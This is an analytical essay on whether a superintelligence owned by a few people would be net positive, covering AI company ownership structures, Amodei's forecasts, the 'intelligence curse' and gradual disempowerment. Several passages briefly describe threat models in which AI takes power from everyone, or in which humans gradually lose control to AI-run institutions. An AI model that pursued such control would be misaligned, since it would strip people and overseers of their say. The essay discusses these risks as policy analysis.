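# Would a superintelligence that speeds up research do more good than harm if a few people own it?

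## What the question asks and where things stand

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including scientific research. Nobody has built one, but a handful of companies are trying. Research produces new medicines, materials and sources of energy, so people have begun to argue about what would happen if one of these companies succeeded and only a few people owned the result.

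The disagreement over this question depends on what "owning" the AI involves. Suppose an AI finds a cure for a common cancer, and one company owns both the AI and the cure. Some people focus on the patients. Many who would have died now live, even a high price doesn't cancel that gain, and anyone can make the drug once the patent expires. Others focus on the company. It found the cure without a university or several thousand scientists, and if it can soon manage without most other workers too, it will have less reason each year to care whether the public is healthy or content. A third group finds both stories believable and thinks that which one comes true depends on legal terms: how heavily the state taxes the company's profits, who holds its shares, and on what conditions hospitals may buy the drug.

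### Ownership, control and access

Owning the AI means holding the legal right to it and to its profits. Controlling it means having the power to decide what it does. Having access means being able to use the AI, or what it discovers, at some price and under some limits.

Small changes to the cancer case show that ownership, control and access can each be concentrated without the others. One family could own every share while an agency answerable to parliament chooses what the AI works on and the law obliges the family to sell the drug at cost to any hospital. Only ownership is then concentrated. Or pension funds could hold the shares for fifty million savers, and the drug could be cheap everywhere, while one chief executive, whom the savers have no practical way to remove, decides which disease comes next, or whether the AI works on disease at all. In that case only control is concentrated.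 And a company with millions of shareholders and a board they really elect could still charge two million dollars for the treatment, so that few people have access to it.

The hopeful argument is mostly about access and the fearful one mostly about control, though people on both sides tend to say "ownership". This is somewhat understandable, because owners often have control and decide who gets access. Shares usually carry votes, and whoever holds a patent usually sets the price. One can check how often this is true at the companies now building advanced AI.

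### Better than what, and for whom

A concentrated superintelligence is "net positive" if it is better overall than some alternative, so the answer can depend on which alternative is chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cancer kills a million people a year. A superintelligence with a single owner produces a cure in 2035, at a price only half of patients can afford. A slower project with many owners would have produced the cure in 2040 and given it to everyone. Compared with a world with no such AI, the single owner saves half a million lives a year. Compared with the slower project, the single owner is 2.5 million lives ahead in 2040, level in 2045, and further behind every year after that. This assumes the price never falls, although real drug prices tend to fall when patents expire. Two people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the outcome was net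 positive, because they were comparing it with different alternatives.

They could also disagree about whose welfare counts. A government might count only its own citizens. Someone who gives equal weight to people not yet born will worry more about a slightly worse arrangement that lasts for centuries than about a five-year delay. They could disagree about what welfare includes, too. If it is health and income, a cheap cure settles much of the question. If it also includes having some say in how one's society runs, a population could become healthier and richer and still lose something important.

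### The assumption that the AI obeys

Alignment means an AI reliably doing what the people who control it intend. Most of the debate assumes alignment, both in the hope that a generous company will use its AI to find a cure and in the fear that a would-be oligarch will use his to keep his position. If the owners can't direct the AI, it matters much less who they are, though they still choose how much to test a system before releasing it and how hard to race their rivals. Apart from those choices, the danger of an AI taking power from everyone, including its owners, is a separate subject.

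The developers do not claim to have secured alignment. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Companies use a prospectus to disclose almost any risk a shareholder might later sue over, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the problem is. It is still a reason to treat the machines' obedience as an assumption on which the whole debate depends.

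### What AI contributes to research in late 2026

The clearest progress is in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and its top tier consists of research-level questions. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish strong systems from stronger ones. Benchmarks leave out a good part of what researchers do, because someone has already chosen the problems and knows how to mark the answers. However, OpenAI has since published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model.

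The most quoted figure for research on AI itself comes from Anthropic (September 2026). In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" covers work under human supervision. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to do the rating. The share has probably risen, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact level.

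Biology is the field closest to the cancer case, and the evidence there is disputed. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's own claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, September 2026) reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, Claude joined research that was already well under way, which is useful but much less than discovering the system from scratch. The disagreement is about credit, but if the enzyme had been a drug, it would also have been about who was entitled to the patent.

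### Who owns the leading developers

Anthropic is the best documented case, because it has just sold shares to the public and had to publish its arrangements. Its stock began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from shares it sold privately to seven technology companies. (Many press reports give $81.3 billion for the offering, which leaves out extra shares the underwriting banks had an option to buy.) The price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

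Anthropic's legal structure deliberately separates profit from power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary version of its prospectus, describes several classes of stock. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mainly go to business partners, have the same claim on profits but no vote. A company set up by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Another class lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the final prospectus sets that majority at four of the seven directors, and the general vote fills the other three seats.

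*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its figures for the two largest corporate stakes from the same final prospectus. The Paypers reports that the founders together hold about 10 percent. That fits the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which total about 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price.

| Holder | Claim on profits | General vote | Directors |
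|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | about 10% | 50.1%, plus votes from their ordinary shares | enough votes to fill three seats |
| Other Class A shareholders, the public among them | much of the remainder | less than 49.9% together | cannot fill a seat alone |
| Amazon | 14.6% | none | none |
| Google | 13.4% | none | none |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | none | elects four |

The percentages for Amazon and Google count only existing shares, while the founders' 10 percent fits a broader count that includes shares the company may still have to issue, so the figures in the column can't simply be added together. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if all of them converted into shares.

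Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, where before most people could hold a stake only indirectly, for instance through shares in Amazon or Google's parent company. Lichtenberg's share counts imply a total of roughly 13.3 billion shares, so the 1.127 billion in the public offering are about 8 percent of the company. Anthropic expected to place up to a fifth of those with individual investors, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026), and a fifth would be less than 2 percent of the company. If the offering changed control at all, it concentrated it further. The founders' special share was new, and Zinner concludes that the offering added to their voting power while leaving the trust's board majority in place. When Anthropic filed the prospectus, four of the trust's five positions were filled, and sitting trustees, not shareholders,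 appoint new ones. Those four people choose most of the board of a trillion-dollar company but have no claim on its profits.

OpenAI reached a similar separation in a different way. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the profit-making company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation then owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Those percentages are out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. The round grew to $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. A shareholder who started with 26 percent and bought nothing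 in that round would have ended with about 22 percent. SoftBank now has 13 percent, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI raised a further $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, took no equity in it, while his co-founder Greg Brockman had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier this year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Brockman's larger stake probably doesn't give him more say than Altman over what the company's models do. The Foundation formally has the last word and can halt the release of a model, according to the reading in Not For Private Gain's *November update*. It is less clear how independent the Foundation is, because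 under the 2025 arrangement all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, with a second due to step back from that board within a year.

Google develops its Gemini models in-house, under a listed parent company. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. There are fewer separate owners than developers, though, because some companies have stakes in more than one developer. Amazon has large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and a smaller one in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both. Google also owns a sizable share of a competitor.

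These partners' Class N shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but the partners have other kinds of influence, which can greatly affect who gets to use the AI and on what terms. Customers who buy Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus. Anthropic has also committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, mostly for the computing power to run its models. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights don't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

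Some of the owners have promised to give much of the money away. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its founders say they will donate 80 percent of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation already has its stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, though it had started the year with $14 million on hand and nearly all of its new wealth was in shares and rights to shares.

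## The case that everyone gains even if a few own it

The most common optimistic argument doesn't depend on promises to give money away. It needs only owners who want to make money, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Disease, expensive energy and much poverty persist mainly because nobody yet knows how to end them cheaply. Research is the bottleneck.
2. A superintelligence would remove much of that bottleneck.
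3. Its discoveries would be non-rival, meaning that one person can use a formula or a design without leaving less of it for others. Discoveries therefore tend to spread, because competitors copy them, patents run out or the owner sells them.
4. An owner who wants profit will usually earn more by selling to many people than by selling to a few.
5. So most people end up far better off than they are now, however small their share of the total.

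Whether selling widely earns the most depends on who the customers are. Suppose a course of a drug costs $5 to make. A thousand very rich patients would pay $1 million each for it, and a hundred million others would pay $50. Selling only to the rich would earn about $1 billion, and selling to everyone at $50 would earn about $4.5 billion, so even an owner who cares only about money would pick the low price. But if there were ten thousand very rich patients, the high price would earn about $10 billion, and the same owner would leave a hundred million people untreated unless he could charge the two groups different prices.

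Optimists can add that innovators have rarely kept most of the value of their inventions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that they keep only a few percent of it.

### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known description of what such research might achieve. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience, describes a world in which everything goes right, and he calls the details guesses.

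His predictions cover the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. It would run as millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is a slightly lower bar than superintelligence in the usual sense, so a superintelligence ought to achieve at least as much.

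Amodei borrows an idea from economics to estimate the speed-up. An air force that is short of planes gains little from another pilot, and a field of research gains little from more intelligence if something else is holding it up. Biology is held up by slow experiments on cells and animals, poor data, the complexity of the body and, later, the rules for trials on humans. He therefore rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days. But he thinks clever researchers can eventually get round many of these obstacles, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

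He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. With many more talented researchers, he thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once. The result would be 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He very much doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years' progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat some of them.

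These figures are Amodei's impressions as a former biologist, and he claims no rigorous method for the predictions he draws from them. The CRISPR example is also chosen with hindsight. For every neglected idea that turned out to be brilliant, dozens may have looked just as good and led nowhere, and someone would have had to test those too.

The Financial Express article *'AI could make humans live up to 150 years'* reports that Amodei expected reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, and a fall of at least 95 percent in both cancer cases and cancer deaths. He also expected cures or prevention for most genetic diseases, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and human lifespans of around 150 years. He called that lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy roughly doubled in the 20th century. The comparison is weak because that doubling came from fewer people dying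 young, and nobody will reach 150 that way. Reaching 150 would take drugs that slow ageing itself, and Amodei concedes that these are hard to test because ageing plays out over decades.

He expected a similar speed-up in neuroscience to cure or prevent most mental illness. One of his reasons was that scientists can experiment on artificial neural networks much more easily than on brains, and the results sometimes carry over. He mentioned a mechanism that researchers found in AI systems before others found it in mice.

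Clinical trials are an obstacle to all this. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. By June 2026 he sounded more worried. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and predicted that AI would overwhelm the process unless governments reformed it. At that pace, a drug that AI discovered in year three would reach patients in year ten or eleven, when the compressed century is supposed to be over.

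Amodei was also much less sure about poor countries. He argued in 2024 that intelligence helps invention directly, whereas economic development also has to overcome corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of treatments that work. He pointed out that many existing treatments still don't reach everyone who needs them. For the patients who go without, research isn't the bottleneck. He was optimistic about getting new medicines to poor countries quickly, but only hopeful about rapid economic growth there, and he wrote that leaving them behind would be a "terrible moral failure".

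AI for Less Suffering quotes his "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world. He put income per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If income per head grew by 20 percent a year, $2,000 would become about $12,400 after ten years and reach $75,000 after twenty.

Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy, since it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped AI could then make courts fairer and public services better, and give people under dictatorships an adviser their governments couldn't block. He admitted these ideas were vague, and he had far less confidence in them than in his medical predictions.

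The medical predictions could come true no matter who owned the AI. This makes them useful to people who think ownership matters little, but for the same reason they aren't evidence about whether the owners would share the benefits.

### What Amodei has written since

Amodei has since become much more worried about ownership. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagined AI and related companies taking in about $3 trillion a year, being worth about $30 trillion in total, and creating personal fortunes "well into the trillions". John D. Rockefeller's wealth, he noted, was about 2 percent of American GDP, or about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had more than that. He feared a concentration of wealth "that will break society", in which a small group steers government policy and everyone else has lost the economic leverage that democracy relies on. He called for progressive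 taxes, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies, and warned other billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

The next month, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". In the June essay, he wrote that economies might get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", and that the main challenge would then be sharing the benefits with everyone. He suggested a basic income or capital accounts for everyone. He also cited the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state.

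In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI's capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. If anything, this claim is bolder than his earlier one, because he now counts from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI.

The most prominent optimist about AI research accepts most of the argument's claims about science, but he doesn't think everyone would gain without taxes and other deliberate measures. As a chief executive, he has reasons to sound both excited about the technology and responsible about the money, so readers may want to discount both a little. Still, he would be unlikely to ask for higher taxes on companies like his own if he wanted only to protect his fortune.

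### A small share of a much larger total

Some people accept that a few owners might end up with nearly everything but think the outcome could still be good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took this view in January 2026 in *Dos Capital*, a reply to an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel had argued that once machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the machines' owners and inequality will grow without limit, so that some families might own galaxies given enough time and space travel.

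Mowshowitz replied that he would happily let others have the galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and neither he nor the people he loves aged or died. He also wondered what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy.

He thinks how much people have matters more than how it compares with what others have. For health this seems plainly right. If a drug cures your daughter's leukaemia, it matters little that the patent's owner is much richer than you. The point is weaker for anything in fixed supply, such as a house in the middle of Paris. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, nobody has a better chance of getting the house, and if a few people become a million times richer, everyone else's chances get worse.

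Mowshowitz cites a recent meta-analysis in *Nature* which, on his reading, found that economic inequality doesn't equate to poor well-being or mental health. But no society researchers have studied comes close to the inequality he was asked to imagine. One reader objected in the comments that individual happiness was the wrong thing to measure, and that what mattered was whether such an unequal society would stay stable enough to protect anyone's property.

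Mowshowitz himself raises a related objection, that enough wealth turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't use their money to tilt elections or buy up the news media. Graham wrote that he could no longer say this of all of them, though he thought such behavior was still rare. Mowshowitz agrees that people are often right to be wary of inequality for this reason. But he thinks living on $10 million a year while other people own galaxies would be fine, as long as the political order is stable.

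That condition matters a great deal, because a thousandfold gain is worth having only if you can keep it, and someone who owns a galaxy full of robots could presumably take it back. Another reader made this point by repeating Mowshowitz's happy declaration and attributing it to "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors". Mowshowitz accepted the scenario only for the sake of argument. He doesn't find it plausible, and expects AIs rather than human heirs to end up in control by default.

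### The cheap generosity argument

Everyone could also gain if the owners were even slightly generous. Suppose total wealth grows a thousandfold and a few people own all of it. If they gave away 1 percent, the gift would be ten times all the wealth in the world today. Split equally among today's population, it would give each person ten times today's average wealth. Most people own less than the average, so they would get far more than ten times what they own now.

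Mowshowitz similarly argues that in such a rich world, a very small tax would give everyone alive a level of comfort that is hard to imagine now, and that private charity could also pay for this. He adds that once people have no leverage, even a government programme is a form of charity.

The argument depends on wealth growing a thousandfold as much as on the owners giving away 1 percent. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI might make economies grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. If wealth grew at the same rate, multiplying it a thousandfold would take about 38 years at 20 percent and about 72 years at 10 percent. After ten years at 20 percent, wealth would be only about six times what it is now, and a gift of 1 percent would equal about 6 percent of today's total. People who lost their jobs in that decade would probably need the owners to give much more, or a government able to tax those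 owners.

Some owners have promised much more. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But they made that promise while they still needed employees, customers and the goodwill of governments. Amodei also complains that many wealthy people in technology now dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

The usual reply to the cheap generosity argument is that great wealth makes other wishes cheap to satisfy too. An owner who would spend 1 percent of his fortune on helping strangers might spend another 1 percent on making them defer to him, or on punishing people who once crossed him. Sharing would make both harder, because someone with ten times today's average wealth doesn't have to flatter anyone or take orders, and can afford to fund a newspaper or an opposition party. So a gift that costs the owner almost nothing could still reduce his status and power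 a good deal. He might prefer to give nothing, or to pay a monthly allowance that stops when the recipient makes trouble.

How serious this is depends partly on the number of owners. If five people hold equal fortunes and only one of them gives away 1 percent, the gift is still worth twice all of today's wealth. One kind owner would therefore be enough, as long as the other four didn't interfere, but a cruel one might do terrible harm if nobody could restrain him. With a single owner, the outcome depends entirely on that person's character, and later on his heir's.

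Rich countries already support millions of people whose work nobody needs, such as pensioners, so sharing evidently doesn't require every recipient to be useful. However, pensioners can vote to protect that support.

### What the optimistic case assumes

The arguments from profit and from generosity both depend on the AI obeying its owners and on some conditions that many people now take for granted.

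Courts must be able to enforce the law against the owners. Otherwise the owners could stop others from using an invention even after its patent expires, and could refuse to pay taxes. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate for governing AI companies. Mowshowitz doubts that property rights would survive a superintelligence. Losing those rights could hurt everyone, because owners who can't rely on the law to protect their fortunes have more reason to acquire the means to protect them themselves.

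There must also be competing sellers, or at least one willing to sell. A sole seller can charge more than a competitor would allow, and can refuse some buyers. For example, under the plan Amodei set out in June, democracies would share chips and the benefits of AI among themselves, deny the chips to their adversaries, and make life outside the coalition steadily less attractive. There may be good military reasons for that, but it could make a Chinese cancer patient's access to a new drug depend on her government's foreign policy.

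The owners must also want something that other people can give them, such as a good name or money. Reputation restrains only owners who care what others think of them, and profit requires customers who can pay. The investor Garry Tan had argued that open markets would serve people better than redistribution. Mowshowitz replied that if human labour is worth nothing, people without capital will starve however far prices fall. In the drug example, treating a hundred million patients was profitable because each had $50 to spend, and most people get their money from their jobs.

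## The case that owners will not share once they do not need people

Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Pessimists about concentrated ownership think the same need explains much else that people take for granted, such as free schools, public hospitals and the vote. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rulers and firms have invested in ordinary people largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
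2. AI and robots could do the work, earn the income that governments tax, and do the fighting and policing.
3. Owners and governments would then gain much less from keeping people healthy, educated and content.
4. People would also have less to withhold. A strike, a tax revolt or a refusal to fight works only against someone who needs the labour, the money or the soldiers.
5. So discoveries would serve the owners first, and would reach everyone else only if the owners pleased.

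Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 45-year-old nurse has a cancer that costs $30,000 to cure. If she recovers, she will pay $10,000 a year in taxes until she retires at 65. Her government would get back $200,000, so even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would pay for the cure. If robots have taken over nursing and every other job she could do, the same cure brings in no taxes. The minister may still pay, out of kindness or because she votes, but he no longer has a financial reason to, and pessimists think that reason mattered more than people like to admit.

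Owners with less reason to share might still share, particularly if they would give up very little by doing so. So a good deal depends on how much of what rulers and firms have done for people came from needing them.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), begins with a scenario in which, by 2030, an AI system can do a junior employee's work faster and better at an ordinary company. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee. Most firms would cut staff gradually. They would stop hiring juniors, lay some off in the next bad year, and then replace more senior employees as the systems improved. Any firm that refused to do this would lose business to its competitors.

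Besides their wages, talented people without money would lose their usual way of overtaking the rich. Drago and Laine point out that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money today, because investors often can't tell who is brilliant, brilliant people are rare, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. But anyone with enough computing power could run another copy of an AI researcher, so money would buy results far more reliably. Drago and Laine fear that whoever was rich when this happened would stay on top for good.

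Drago and Laine then compare AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, and the resource curse is the claim that such states serve their citizens worse than states that depend on taxing them. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, roads and courts because they help people earn more, while a government funded by oil gains mainly from getting the oil to port. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where almost three quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is imperfect because untapped minerals bring in no income and the country has also suffered long wars.

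Drago and Laine argue that AI resembles oil because it takes enormous capital to obtain, a few firms and states will probably control it, and whoever earns money from it won't need the public for revenue. They therefore expect governments to spend less on schooling and welfare. They accept the common reply that parents may always want human teachers, but doubt that anyone would have a reason to fund the schools. Educating a child would no longer produce a taxpayer, and parents without jobs couldn't afford fees. A country that taxed AI companies heavily to give everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that let those companies reinvest their profits.

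Drago and Laine argue that companies could prosper even if most people had no money to spend, because companies and states could trade land, energy, chips and robots with each other. They would produce whatever the owners wanted, such as a colony on Mars or better personal protection.

Drago and Laine also suggest a way to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway got about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If other rich countries came to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun. But a country that taxed AI companies heavily to pay every citizen a dividend would have the same figures, so one would also have to check how the government spent the money.

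Drago and Laine write that states and companies care about people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, not out of kindness. But elsewhere in the series they give a broader account of why states have come to care more over the past few centuries. It includes the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology that made it affordable to help the poor, and the advantage a state gained from having free, prosperous and educated citizens. AI would make help even cheaper, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict, but it would remove the advantage of having such citizens. To show how much such advantages can matter, they describe the shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have the best weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and economic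 inequality fell.

People who argue that owners will not share don't estimate how much moral ideas, wealth and self-interest each contributed to the provision of schools and hospitals, although their argument depends on it. If moral ideas were the main reason, schools and hospitals could survive long after anyone needed workers. Oil states have a mixed record of looking after their citizens, and Norway does it very well.

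They think solving alignment wouldn't remove the problem, because an aligned AI would obey the people whose incentives have changed. A government that wants to replace its police officers with machines can do so more safely if the machines are obedient. Developers could instead build AI that refuses to help anyone concentrate wealth or power, but Drago has argued that such a system would be hard to sell to the corporations most likely to want that help. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses the name "Phase 2" for the problems that remain after people have made AI obedient and prevented the worst disasters.

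One objection is that AI isn't really a resource. When Drago first published the idea, a reader pointed out that an oilfield keeps roughly the same value whatever its owner does, whereas an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors and can't simply collect rent. Drago told another reader that he was comparing incentives, not claiming that AI would literally behave like a resource. He and Laine think the differences between AI and oil mostly make matters worse. Oil can run out, so an oil state has some reason to prepare its people for other work, and it still needs people to run the wells, the army and the civil service. AI wouldn't run out, and it could do those jobs too.

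This reply is stronger on the word "resource" than on competition. Rival AI companies would lower each other's prices, which would help anyone who still had money to spend. But the reader who brought up competition wasn't reassured by it. He thought an owner living comfortably off his assets might at least ignore someone's potato field, while a company in a desperate race might want the land.

In Drago and Laine's best case, the world resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. Everyone lives well, but people without capital can't affect anything beyond their own social circle. Drago and Laine don't think this is inevitable, and they propose spreading AI to individuals and strengthening democratic institutions to prevent it.

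### Gradual disempowerment

The owners do well in the intelligence curse, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how nearly everyone, perhaps including the owners, could lose influence without anyone seizing power.

They argue that people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with their interests in two ways. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because these systems have always needed people to run them, and a system that starves or ruins too many people eventually breaks down. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

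People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. Pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Cafés sell coffee because people have wages to buy it with. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and companies increasingly produce things for other AI-run companies. In a milder version, people stay rich through shares or a basic income but have less and less influence on what the economy produces. In a harsher version, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable even though entertainment is almost free.

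Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, several years of good pay rises would give workers little evidence that their wages would stay high.

Culture has also needed people, because ideas spread only if someone passes them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. But AI can already write stories and songs and keep people company, and it might eventually create, spread and even consume culture with little human involvement. A harmful idea could then spread without healthy followers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder possibility to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the countries where they live.

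States have needed taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that knows this has to be careful about what it orders. AI could take over much of policing and surveillance, and could draft laws too complicated for most people to understand. Elections might continue, but voters and even politicians could gradually lose control over what the government does.

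This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that makes a person check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear losing to one that doesn't. Trying to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, nobody need be poor, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needs them for revenue.

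The owners may lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite another writer's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The owners of AI companies might similarly leave one decision after another to their machines until they controlled very little. In that case, spreading ownership would solve less than many people hope, because a company with fifty million shareholders would be under the same pressure to let AI decide as one with five.

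In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic guesses that this kind of outcome is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that really served them might make better decisions and even leave them with more control over their circumstances. People might also be able to deal with the problems as they appeared.

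Kulveit and colleagues expect that to be difficult, because people would have to respond through the same elections, markets and public debates that were losing their force, and a country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind the others economically. They describe these mechanisms but don't measure them, so it is hard to say how fast any of this would happen. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long delay at any stage would give governments and voters more time to adapt.

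### Dean Ball's refusal of the trade

The owners could answer some of these fears by sharing generously, but Dean Ball thinks that wouldn't be enough. Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, and OpenAI hired him in 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). On 20 August he launched the team's blog, Intelligence Age (originally AI Futures), with an essay on the concentration of power. When he reposted it in his own newsletter, he stressed that the views were his and not OpenAI's.

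Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people. Rulers needed soldiers who would obey and workers who would pay taxes, so they had to bargain with the public. If machines can do the fighting and data centres can supply the revenue, rulers may no longer need to bargain. People might still vote and be free under the constitution, but they would have little influence. Ball writes that no amount of scientific discovery, technological progress or economic growth would justify losing individual autonomy in the long run.

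Ball would reject the trade however large the gains, even if AI delivered twice the medical progress Amodei predicts. Someone who would happily live for 150 years in comfort under a stable oligarchy disagrees with Ball about what makes a life or a society good, and no forecast about AI would settle that disagreement.

Taken literally, Ball's position seems to require a mother to refuse a cure for her daughter, and for every other child with the same disease, if the cure meant that people lost their say in politics for good. That is hard to accept, partly because a child who dies has no autonomy either. But Ball is talking about a permanent loss that would affect every later generation, while many of the cures might eventually have arrived anyway. So one could agree with him about this trade without believing that autonomy outweighs everything else. A more practical reason to agree is that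 people without any power couldn't do much if the owners later stopped supplying the cures.

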